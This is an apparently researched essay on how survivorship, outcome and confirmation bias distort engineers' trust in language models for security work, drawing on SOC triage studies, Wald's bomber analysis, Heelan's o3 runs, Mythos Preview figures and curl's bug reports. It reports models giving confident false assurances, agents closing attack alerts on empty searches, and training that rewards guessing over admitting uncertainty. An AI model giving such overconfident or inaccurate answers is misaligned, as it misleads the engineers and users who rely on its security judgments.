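# Survivorship bias and other cognitive biases in engineers' reliance on language models for security work

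## The security tasks given to language models and the two ways an answer can be wrong

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text or code in answer to a request. In security work, engineers use models to write code that handles logins and payments, search existing code for vulnerabilities, sort alerts from monitoring systems, and write up incidents. Many of the answers are good, but some are wrong and read just like the good ones. Whether an engineer notices depends partly on cognitive biases, which are systematic tendencies to make judgments that the evidence doesn't support. Survivorship bias means judging a whole group by the cases that remain visible after others have been filtered out, as when an engineer rates a tool by only the errors that came to light. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated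 system's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own checking.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns which strings of words are likely in a very large collection of text. In post-training, the developers adjust it further, often to make its answers more useful and less often wrong. Much likely text is true, but not all of it, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would leave errors even if the training text contained none. They compare producing valid statements with the easier task of classifying statements as valid or wrong. Any model that produces text can also be used to classify it, so the error rate in producing text is at least roughly twice the error rate in classifying it. Classification fails where facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the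 birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The answer to a security question often depends on arbitrary local facts, such as whether one company's gateway strips a certain header before a request reaches the code. A model's training text probably doesn't contain that fact.

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training does not cure the problem because most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune for test scores also tune for guessing. The people whose preferences steer post-training also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). A confident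 tone is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. How far developers can fix the problem is unsettled. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses both a proof that no model can avoid such falsehoods on every input and evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

### What engineers ask models to do

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy in AI code writing. The lowest is autocomplete, where a person accepts each suggestion before it enters the file. Autonomous agents are near the top. In these systems, a model plans a change, runs commands and tests, and submits the result. A person approves only the finished outcome, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has looked at it. The paper also cites an audit of 200 "vibe-coded" applications,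 whose makers describe the software in plain language and leave most of the writing to an AI system. More than 90% contained at least one vulnerability, though that figure alone does not show whether applications written by hand would have fared better.

Vulnerability research starts with existing code and looks for its weaknesses. The preprint *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) gathers the published evidence on language models in this field. It divides the research into four tasks: discovering a flaw, validating it (usually by producing an input that triggers it), patching it, and checking that the patch removes the cause without breaking the software.

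A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. Its analysts triage alerts, deciding which are real and urgent and which they can close. The number of alerts makes this hard. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) report in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction correspond to confirmed compromises. SOC staff also use models to draft incident summaries and to write detection rules, the patterns a monitoring system uses to recognise an attack.

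Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, classified 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire put to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than thirty in early 2024. The model had no access to the internet or to the firm's own systems, so analysts pasted in whatever they wanted explained. The largest group of queries, 31%, asked about computer commands, such as what a line found in a log would do or what its parts meant. Another 22% asked for writing or editing, mostly of incident descriptions and alert text ("make this better"), and 11% concerned code, scripts and search patterns, including patterns for filtering logs. Only about 4% of all queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% did, and those came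 from seven analysts.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to interpret evidence and made the decisions themselves, but explanations and verdicts can be hard to separate. Replies to questions about commands often included inferences about intent, warnings of suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. An analyst who asks what a command does and reads that it is a routine backup has received a verdict without requesting one. The participants were also volunteers from a single company, one of whom wrote about 600 of the queries, and the researchers did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether they led to better decisions.

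More recent accounts also describe a wide range of uses. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) identified 15 in interviews with 25 SOC practitioners. Some newer systems let the model decide the verdict. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested in 2026 search the logs on their own and then either close the alert or pass it to a person.

### A password-reset function

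Suppose an engineer pastes a password-reset function into a model and asks whether it is safe. When a user requests a reset, the site usually emails them a link containing a token, a long random string that lets anyone who presents it set a new password. OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, a widely used security guide, requires that tokens be random, long enough to resist guessing, securely stored, single-use, short-lived, and linked to an individual user.

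The engineer's function meets every requirement except linking the token to a user. It checks that the submitted token exists, has not expired and has not been used, then changes the password of whichever account is named in the request. An attacker can request a reset for their own account, receive a genuine token by email, and submit it with somebody else's username to take over that person's account.

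The model replies that the function is safe because the random generator is sound, tokens expire after an hour and the code deletes them after use. These statements are all true, but the function is not safe. It fails to enforce a short rule from PentesterLab's *Password Reset Code Review and Pentest Checklist*: "A token valid for one user must not work for another." Nothing on the screen looks wrong because the fault is a missing line.

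Weak password recovery is an ordinary kind of flaw, with an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of kinds of software flaw that the American organisation MITRE maintains. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* page of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 431 recorded vulnerabilities of this kind. One of them, CVE-2026-25858 in a software package called mall, closely resembles the example. According to CIRCL, the reset flow returned the one-time code in its response and never verified that the person asking owned the telephone number, so anyone who knew or could guess a number could take over the account.

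### False alarms and false assurances

Ground truth is the actual state of affairs used to score an output. An output can differ from it in two ways. A false alarm is a report of a problem that doesn't exist. A false assurance is a claim that something is safe, or a report of no problems, when a real problem exists, as with the "yes" about the reset function.

A false alarm is more likely to be discovered than a false assurance. If the model had wrongly reported that the token generator was predictable, the engineer would have opened the generator, read its documentation and found the mistake, which would have taken half an hour. When the model wrongly answers "Yes, it is safe", the engineer has no reported problem to investigate and merges the code. The mistake then stays hidden until a later reviewer, a penetration tester or an attacker finds it. The same problem arises in SOC work, where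 a closed alert may receive no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues point out. It is just as easy to overlook a compromised account missing from an incident summary, or a detection rule that never matches. The pattern also holds when the reader is a model. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models false notes about code and found that they disputed the false alarms far more often than the false assurances.

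Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and the miss rate is the share of real problems that a tool or reviewer fails to report. If a program contains 20 vulnerabilities and a tool reports ten problems, nine of them real, its precision is 90% and its miss rate is 55%. The precision can be calculated by checking the ten reports, but the miss rate requires a list of all 20 vulnerabilities. Nobody has such a list for real software, and Lbath and colleagues give this as a reason for scoring systems by precision.

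Tests of false-alarm filters can have the same gap. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) discusses a filter that used a model to dismiss false warnings from static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it. Two experts confirmed 43 sampled warnings as false alarms, and the filter had dismissed 37 of them. The sample contained no confirmed real bugs, so the test could not measure how many real bugs the filter would have dismissed.

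Researchers can measure misses when they know in advance which alerts belong to an attack. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity that included a staged attack, and gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts to agents built in five common ways on the same underlying model. The attack accounted for 225 of the alerts, and the five designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of those 225. The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result shows only that one particular search found nothing.

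A redesigned system, which demanded stronger evidence before closing an alert, missed 3.1% of attack alerts, or about seven, compared with about 91 for the best earlier design. But it sent more alerts to people, 18.4% of the total, up from 8.5–14.0%. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download), scored about as well in the same arrangement. The improvement is large, but the researchers designed the system after studying failures on these same alerts. Also, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules, so the miss rate could be different for a more varied attack.

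Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. The base rate, the share of all examined cases that are the thing sought, was 18% in that test. A program that closed every alert unread would have been right 82% of the time and missed the whole attack.

### Context outside the code

Whether a flaw is exploitable depends on the system around it. CERIAS's *New Myths for Old* (2026), an essay from Purdue University's security research centre, gives the example of a wrong buffer length, a mistake about how much data a piece of memory can hold. The mistake may be harmless behind a component that has already validated the input, but it may be exploitable on a service that outsiders can reach. Many alerts in a security operations centre (SOC) also require local knowledge to judge, because the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation.

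Missing context can cause either error. If another component confirms that a token belongs to the named account before calling the reset function, the function is safe and a warning would be a false alarm. The engineer's system has no such component, so the function is vulnerable there. The function's code is identical in both cases, so a model cannot tell from that code alone whether the function is safe.

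CERIAS goes further, arguing that a model lacks information about which flaws matter in a given setting. This applies more to a model given only a pasted function than to a 2026 agent, which can often read the whole codebase and try to trigger the flaw. Such agents have more of this information, but not all of it. Jha and colleagues note that codebases frequently exceed what a model can read at one time, so the surrounding software selects the files that seem relevant, and that the files may not show which services face the internet.

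### Reliance, and how capable models now are

Over-reliance means accepting outputs that a reasonable check would have shown to be wrong. The engineer who merges the reset function over-relies, since a trial with two test accounts would have exposed the flaw in minutes. An engineer who accepts a wrong answer that no reasonable check would have caught does not over-rely. Under-reliance means rejecting correct outputs, as when a colleague who has investigated several false alarms stops reading the model's findings and discards a true one. According to Liu and Gao's summary, human factors researchers call these errors misuse and disuse, and have found that false alarms often cause disuse. Appropriate reliance requires trust that matches the aid's reliability.

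As of late 2026, language models' security findings are often reliable. Lbath and colleagues find that by October 2025 agents could discover, validate and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention, and that the best systems' findings now prove correct about as often as an expert's. In May 2026, independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricts to selected partners. In October 2026, 94.5% of the reports that researchers produced with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on one production codebase proved correct.

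Report quality has improved quickly. About 5% of the reports that curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received in 2025 were valid, and its maintainer complained about the volume. By October 2026 he was describing a high volume of high-quality reports. The evidence on patches is weaker. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that 0.53% of the fixes from its Defense Factory pipeline had to be rolled back, but that rate doesn't count fixes that broke nothing and left the vulnerability open, since nobody would have a reason to roll them back.

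An engineer who receives a vulnerability report from one of these systems therefore has good reason to take it seriously. The same percentages help much less with the password-reset question, because they count only problems that a system reported and someone then checked, and "this function is safe" reports no problem. A system with a strong record on reported problems may still give false assurances rarely or often, and the engineer cannot tell from the wording of a "yes" whether it is correct.

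## Survivorship bias in an engineer's own experience

An engineer who cannot tell from the wording of a model's "yes" whether it is correct may rely on experience instead. The model has approved dozens of functions, the engineer has merged them, and the engineer has heard of no problems. How strong this evidence is depends on the cases the engineer never hears about. The usual illustration of this problem comes from the Second World War.

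### Wald and the returning aircraft

In the popular story, the American military of 1943 is losing bombers and wants to add armour. The planes that return have many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so the officers plan to armour the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, tells them to armour the engines, because planes hit there were not coming back. In McGill University's version, Wald recommends armour wherever the returning planes had no marks.

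Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, traced the evidence for the story to eight technical memoranda by Wald and two vague passages in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the group. The memoranda give no advice about armour. A postscript accepts part of the legend. Wallis wrote in another note that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald worked from the premise that planes hit in vulnerable parts were less likely to return. The mistake in the story was therefore probably real, but Casselman calls the confrontation with the officers "plausible reconstruction". According to CNA, the research organisation that published the memoranda in 1980, analysts later applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

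The memoranda estimate what happened to the lost planes from the damage to the others. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, works through an invented mission of 400 planes, of which 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. He assumes that enemy fire accounts for all 41 missing planes, so 160 planes must have taken at least one hit. Let s be the probability that a plane survives a single hit, and suppose that earlier hits do not weaken it. Wald then imagines that the guns had fired dummy bullets and every plane had come home. The 68 planes with one hit would have been 68/s planes, the 29 with two would have been 29/s², and so on, and the total must be 160:

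68/s + 29/s² + 12/s³ + 10/s⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85, so a single hit brings down a plane about 15% of the time.

One memorandum extends the method to parts of the plane. In the same example, the engines make up 26.9% of the surface but took only 39 of the 202 hits on returning planes, or 19.3%. If gunfire spreads evenly over the plane, some engine hits are missing from the sample, and the size of the shortfall shows how dangerous such hits are. The chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.85 × 19.3/26.9, or 0.61. An engine hit therefore has a 0.39 chance of bringing a plane down, compared with 0.05 for a hit on the fuselage.

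Wald points out that this result could not be derived from the returning planes alone. If all the hits on them are in one area, the guns may never hit the rest of the plane, or a hit there may always be fatal. The returning planes would look the same in both cases. Wald also needed information from outside the sample about how gunfire spreads over a plane. The military could work this out from the guns or measure it by firing dummy bullets.

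### The record an engineer sees

An engineer who counts past successes has a similar gap in the data. It is worse in one respect, because Wald knew that 41 planes were missing, while the engineer counts a flawed change as a success if nobody has noticed the flaw.

Suppose a share q of the outputs an engineer accepts is wrong, and the engineer eventually notices a wrong one with probability d. True reliability is 1 − q, but the engineer knows that only a share qd of the accepted outputs is wrong, so apparent reliability is 1 − qd.

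Suppose an engineer accepts 200 changes, and 20 of them (10%) contain a security flaw. If 5% of such flaws come to light within a year, the engineer hears of one and sees a success rate of 99.5%, when the true rate is 90%. If the flaws were as easy to notice as ordinary functional bugs, and 80% came to light, the engineer would hear of 16 and see a success rate of 92%, close to the true rate.

One flaw is only the average. If flaws come to light independently, the chance that none of the 20 does so in a year is 0.95 to the power of 20, so about 36% of engineers in this position would see no flaws come to light that year.

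Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after one has seen some evidence, shows how little a quiet year reveals about any single change. The probability that a change is flawed, given that nothing has come to light, is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd) = 0.10 × 0.95 / 0.995 ≈ 9.5%

It was 10% before the year began. A flawed change stays quiet for a year with probability 95% and a sound one with certainty, so quiet hardly distinguishes them. Even ten quiet years at the same rate would only lower the figure to about 6%. The calculation comes out very differently for flaws that are easy to notice:

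| Chance that a flaw comes to light within a year | Flaws noticed, out of 20 | Apparent reliability (true figure 90%) | Chance that a change is flawed after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 99.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 4 | 98% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 10 | 95% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 16 | 92% | 2.2% |

An engineer's record of known flaws gives only the product qd, the fraction of changes that are flawed multiplied by the fraction of those flaws that are caught. One known flaw in 200 changes is consistent with a tool that is wrong 10% of the time and caught in 5% of those cases, or with one that is wrong 0.5% of the time and always caught. As with Wald's two areas, telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as a random audit of accepted changes. Without it, an engineer can rank the worse tool above the better one. A tool with flaws in 2% of its changes, 80% of which are caught, would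 appear 98.4% reliable, while the tool with flaws in 10% would appear 99.5% reliable.

The 10% is an assumption, though not an outlandish one. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (October 2025) provides the nearest measurement, reporting detectable weaknesses in about 12% of the AI-attributed files it covers on GitHub, the code-hosting site. A file is not the same unit as a change, and newer models may do better, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, described progress as slow at the end of October 2026. The 5% is a guess, and the argument for a low number depends on how security flaws are discovered.

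### Why security flaws stay quiet

Ordinary use exposes bugs that make a program fail, but it can leave security flaws unnoticed. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Intel's librealsense software in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The program failed with an error, and a maintainer fixed it about three weeks later. In another project, hysteria2, Copilot wrote a call that runs a command through the system shell, which lets an attacker inject other commands if user input ever reaches it. The call worked as intended, so no malfunction would have prompted anyone to look at it. A developer later replaced it to improve security.

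Like the shell call, the password-reset function works correctly for honest users, who submit their own token with their own username. A thousand successful resets look the same to the engineer as they would if the function were sound. The fault appears only when someone submits a token with another person's username, as testers and attackers do.

An attacker who succeeds has good reason to keep quiet, so people may not notice the break-in until long afterwards, or may blame it on a stolen password. The flaw counts towards d only if investigators find the faulty function, the engineer who merged it hears about it, and the engineer remembers that a model had called it safe. Suppose that people discover half of all flaws within a year, that the responsible engineer hears about 40% of those, and that the engineer connects a quarter of the flaws they hear about to the model's answer. Then d is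 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that d can be very low even when people discover many of the flaws.

Tracing a flaw to a model is difficult even for researchers who set out to do it. A laboratory at Georgia Tech runs the Vibe Security Radar, which looks for published vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* explains that the researchers start from the commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed a vulnerability and work back to the commit that introduced it. They then look for an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag, and use AI agents to judge whether the generated code contributed to the flaw. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports 74 confirmed cases from a scan of more than 43,000 security advisories, with 35 of the cases from March 2026.

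That count includes only the cases that remained visible. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told Infosecurity Magazine that the true number in open-source software was probably five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700. Copilot's inline suggestions leave no signature. OpenClaw, a project that relies heavily on AI-written code, had over 300 advisories, but its developers had stripped out most of the markers, and Zhao's team could confirm only about 20. The method also needs a fix to start from, and only 24% of the advisories scanned by late March had one, according to the project's dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*. Zhao's multiplier is an estimate, but an engineer working from memory is unlikely to trace flaws better than a team with the full commit history.

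OpenClaw is also evidence that d can be high. Georgia Tech SSLab's dashboard includes a flaw in which an empty list of permitted users let everybody in. The flaw affected versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23. If those version numbers are dates, it was public within about a month, because the dashboard's coverage ended on 24 March. A project with 300 advisories evidently has many people examining it, unlike most private code. Models that are good at finding vulnerabilities should also raise d, but only in code that somebody asks them to search.

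### Larger records with the same gap

Studies of public repositories cover far more code than one engineer will ever merge, and several report favorable results for AI-written code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) identifies the commit that came immediately before each human bug fix in the same file. Commits by the agent Claude Code were in that position 0.33 times as often as their share of all commits would predict. The figure was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, two other agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bug fixes back to the changes that caused them and also finds no association between agents' contributions and increased defect risk.

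A bug enters these counts only after someone has found and fixed it. Missing bugs distort a comparison less than an absolute figure, and the comparison is fair if people notice AI-written and human-written bugs equally often. But the two kinds of code may serve different purposes. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which covers commits from 2022 to 2025, finds AI-written code mostly in tests, documentation, refactoring and boilerplate, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configuration. Agents may have caused fewer visible bugs partly because they worked on easier files. The same paper reports that AI-introduced defects persist longer where review is shallow.

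Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines of code that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects, tracking each line until someone changed it or 2025 ended. At any given moment, maintainers were 17% less likely to change an agent's line than a human's line in the same project when each merged contribution was weighted equally. When each line was weighted equally, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers point out that code may stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has found its defects yet. If agents' code lasted longer because its defects surfaced later, bug fixes should make up a larger share of its eventual changes. They made up 35.6%, compared with 32.5% for human code, and the researchers see no sign in this small gap that defects in agents' code surface later.

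Their test is reasonable for bugs that surface within the study period, which lasted at least five months for every line. A security flaw that nobody had found by December 2025 produced no bug fix, so it could not affect either percentage.

Even the visible bugs are hard to count. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, November 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, analyses the projects in 88 ways. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, the method changed the size of the difference from human code but almost never its direction. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the result depended on the method. Rahman and colleagues also applied the design of an earlier study, by Xia and Miller, to their own data. Xia and Miller had found that agents' code attracts more corrective maintenance, but in the new analysis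 that result depended on how the purpose of each commit was classified.

Static analysis can find problems that nobody has noticed. Liu and colleagues ran it on the code before and after each of 302,600 AI-authored commits and recorded 484,366 new issues. Most concerned maintainability, and some of the rest may be false alarms. Of the issues the researchers tracked, 22.7% were still present in the latest versions of the projects. Developers did not necessarily notice the other 77.3%, because the method counts an issue as gone once it no longer appears in the code, and a developer who rewrites a file for another reason can delete a flaw without learning it was there.

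### Outcome bias and confirmation bias

Survivorship bias arises from the sample. An engineer can reason correctly from 199 successes in 200 and still be badly wrong about the tool, because some of the apparent successes are failures that nobody has noticed.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. For example, an engineer merges the reset function without testing it, no attacker happens to try it, and the engineer concludes that skipping the test was sensible. If every flaw came to light immediately, survivorship bias would disappear, since the engineer would see the true success rate of 90%. Outcome bias could remain, because nine out of ten untested merges would turn out well and each would look like a good decision. Whether skipping the test was a good decision depends on how the harm from a stolen account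 compares with the few minutes a test takes. Outcome bias can also lead a manager to blame a careful reviewer for a flaw that no reasonable check would have caught.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. An engineer who trusts the model tests the reset function with a single account, sees the password change, and stops, although a test with two accounts could have proved the model wrong. Confirmation bias therefore lowers d and makes the model's record look better, which gives the engineer more reason to trust it next time.

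In an observational study of developers presented in 2026 at ICSE, a software engineering conference, researchers rarely saw the category of bias that includes survivorship bias. However, a mistake that builds up over months of merges with no apparent problems would be hard to spot by watching someone work.

### When experience does teach

Engineers do learn what their tools are good at when they soon find out which of the answers they accepted were wrong. A script for sorting log files either runs or stops with an error, and garbled output is often obvious within minutes. If 10% of such scripts are wrong and the engineer notices 80% of the errors within a week, 50 scripts will produce about four visible failures, enough for a rough but useful estimate of the model's reliability. If 10% of security changes are also wrong but only 5% of those errors come to light in a year, 200 changes will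 produce about one visible failure in that time, and by then the engineer may well be using a different model.

Someone who tries to reproduce each reported vulnerability, as curl's maintainer has to, soon learns what fraction of the reports are real (the precision). They learn very little about what fraction of real vulnerabilities went unreported (the miss rate).

The same split occurs in alert triage, detection rules and incident summaries. Engineers can therefore become good at judging a model's false alarms while learning little about its false assurances, and they may not realise that their confidence comes only from their experience with false alarms.

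A model's performance on visible tasks is some evidence of its performance on hidden ones, since a model that writes better code probably also judges code better. But nobody can tell how strong that connection is from a record of working scripts.

Pooling the experience of many engineers helps in part. Zhao, in Georgia Tech's account, calls for a "feedback loop" that would identify which tools, patterns and workflows create the most risk. A thousand engineers with 20 flaws each would hear of about a thousand flaws in a year and could learn which kinds recur. Their combined success rate would still appear to be 99.5%, because pooling adds cases without changing the chance that any one flaw is discovered.

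Flaws also may not surface independently of one another. Zhao observes that models tend to repeat the same mistakes, so an attacker who finds a pattern in one codebase can scan thousands of others for it, and *AI Code in the Wild* reports near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects. An engineer's 20 flaws might be one mistake made 20 times. If all 20 surface together or not at all, the chance that none surfaces in a year rises from 36% to 95%, and in the other 5% of cases the engineer learns about all of them at once.

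## Survivorship bias in published reports of AI bug finding

Engineers also judge models by what other people publish about them. A researcher who uses a model to find a serious vulnerability has something to write about, while one whose scan produced nothing, or a week of false alarms, usually doesn't. Readers therefore see successes from an unknown number of attempts. A verified success proves that a model can find that kind of flaw, but an engineer can't infer from it how often the same model would find a flaw in other code, or how many wrong reports would come with it. Working that out requires data on failures too, and a few people have published their failed attempts.

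### Heelan's hundred runs

In May 2025 the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan reported in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that OpenAI's o3 model had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. He also reported how often the model had failed.

Heelan had been auditing ksmbd, a part of the kernel that shares files over a network, and had already found a use-after-free flaw there by hand. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using memory it has already released, and an attacker may be able to fill that memory with their own data. To test o3 on this known flaw, Heelan gave it about 3,300 lines of code that contained the flaw, asked it to look for use-after-free flaws, and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model could not run the code or use any other tool. He made the same request 100 times.

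o3 found the flaw in eight runs. In 66 runs it concluded that the code had no bug, and Heelan counted another 28 reports as false alarms. (The counts add up to 102, perhaps because two runs produced two reports each.) The most common result was therefore a false assurance about code that an attacker could reach over the network. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, found the flaw in three runs out of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it. With numbers this small, the gap between eight and three could be chance.

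Heelan then gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands, about 12,000 lines, and ran the request another 100 times. Only one run found the known flaw. In the other outputs, he found a report of a similar flaw he hadn't known about, in the code that logs a user out. This flaw, CVE-2025-37899, let one connection release the user's record while a second was still using it. Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1:50.

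If 100 engineers had each tried his first test once, about eight would have had a discovery to announce, and nobody would have heard from the rest. The second test depended even more on luck. If the new flaw turned up in one run out of 100 on average, someone who repeated all 100 runs would have had a 37% chance of never seeing it.

Heelan also used his own skill to filter the output. He had just audited this code, so he could recognise a correct report among dozens of wrong ones. Some of o3's reports on the first flaw showed that the fix he had proposed for it was insufficient, but he doubted that, with so many wrong reports, he would have read each one carefully enough to notice.

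o3 is now several generations old, and its 8% is no guide to what a 2026 model would detect. The counts below for newer models start from the reports that a scan produced, not from repeated runs on a known flaw, so they give a precision but no miss rate.

### Precision when vulnerabilities are rare

A ratio of 1:50 sounds hopeless, but even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Let t be the detection rate, the share of vulnerable cases that the tool flags (one minus the miss rate). Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of safe cases that it flags, and let b be the base rate. Then

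precision = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose a tool with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% examines 100,000 functions, of which 100 (0.1%) are vulnerable. It flags 90 of the vulnerable functions and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Its precision is 90/5,085, or about 1.8%, so an engineer reads about 55 false alarms for each real flaw. The same tool looks excellent in a test where half the functions are vulnerable:

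| Base rate | Real flaws flagged, per 100,000 functions | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise "90% detection" in every row. At the lowest base rate, the tool could reach 94% precision with the same detection rate only if it flagged no more than about one safe function in 18,000. Some systems reduce false alarms by automatically validating findings before a person reads them.

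The false-alarm rate depends on which safe code the testers choose. If a benchmark contains only vulnerable code, a program that flags everything gets a perfect score. Adding simple, obviously harmless functions doesn't help much, because false alarms tend to come from safe code that looks risky, such as a function that skips a check because its caller has already made it. A stricter benchmark pairs each vulnerable function with its patched version, which may differ by a single line. The model gets credit only when it flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one, so a program that flags everything scores zero.

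### The Mythos Preview announcement

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system. The company restricted the model to roughly 50 organisations under its Project Glasswing programme. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a response published on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote that the public had seen only a "highlight reel".

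Schneier and Lie mainly complained that Anthropic had not published the rate of false alarms in Mythos's unfiltered output. Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, but that figure covers only the severity of selected findings and doesn't show how many others were wrong. Schneier and Lie pointed to independent tests of similar models, in which a model that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible flaws in patched code. They also expected Mythos to do worse on software unlike its training data, such as industrial control systems and medical devices.

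Anthropic published its first counts in May. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, almost all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 valid (the 90.6% mentioned earlier) but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

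By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's (2026) count of candidates from Mythos Preview and other Claude models had grown to 37,966. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. About one in 17 reviewed findings was therefore a false alarm, which is a substantial answer to Schneier and Lie and far below the rate implied by Heelan's 1:50.

But the firms had not reviewed the other 31,590 candidates, so the precision of the whole set could be anywhere from 16%, if all of those were false, to 99%, if all were real. The true figure may well be close to 94%, but the reviewed findings are not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that look most serious. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the independent check, and warns that these may include false positives.

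Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% counted as "valid" includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings. A "won't fix" finding is a real bug that the maintainer is unlikely to act on, perhaps because no attacker could normally reach the code. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, partly because many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined the programme's public ledger about five months after the launch. He questioned the true-positive rate because 247 entries were marked as withdrawn or duplicate and only 202 as fixed. The inference is weak, because Anthropic also withdraws and replaces an entry when someone edits its details. His comparison of severity ratings is stronger. Among findings that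 both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. The outside firms' ratings in May show a similar pattern.

Schneier's later post on Schneier on Security, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details. On the second point, Anthropic replies that the industry usually keeps a flaw private while users are still exposed to it. By November maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them. A low number of patches could mean that many reports were unimportant or that maintainers had more work than they could handle. Anthropic says that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

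Anthropic's figures cover open-source projects, so they don't show how Mythos performs on the specialised software that Schneier and Lie worried about. They also don't include a miss rate. Results from Glasswing's partners have similar gaps. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's account gives no number for either rate.

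### What curl's maintainers received

A program's maintainers see every report they receive, including the bad ones, so their records suffer less from selective publication. Curl's record covers the improvement mentioned earlier, from AI-written junk in 2025 to what the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, calls "high quality chaos" in *The pressure*.

Curl began paying rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities in April 2019. After six years the project had received 520 reports and confirmed 78 vulnerabilities, or 15%, according to a post on Stenberg's social media account, bagder. In 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5%. Many reports described flaws that did not exist, and Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled some people whose reports looked more respectable. Each false report took time to disprove. He ended the rewards on 31 January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive for made-up reports.

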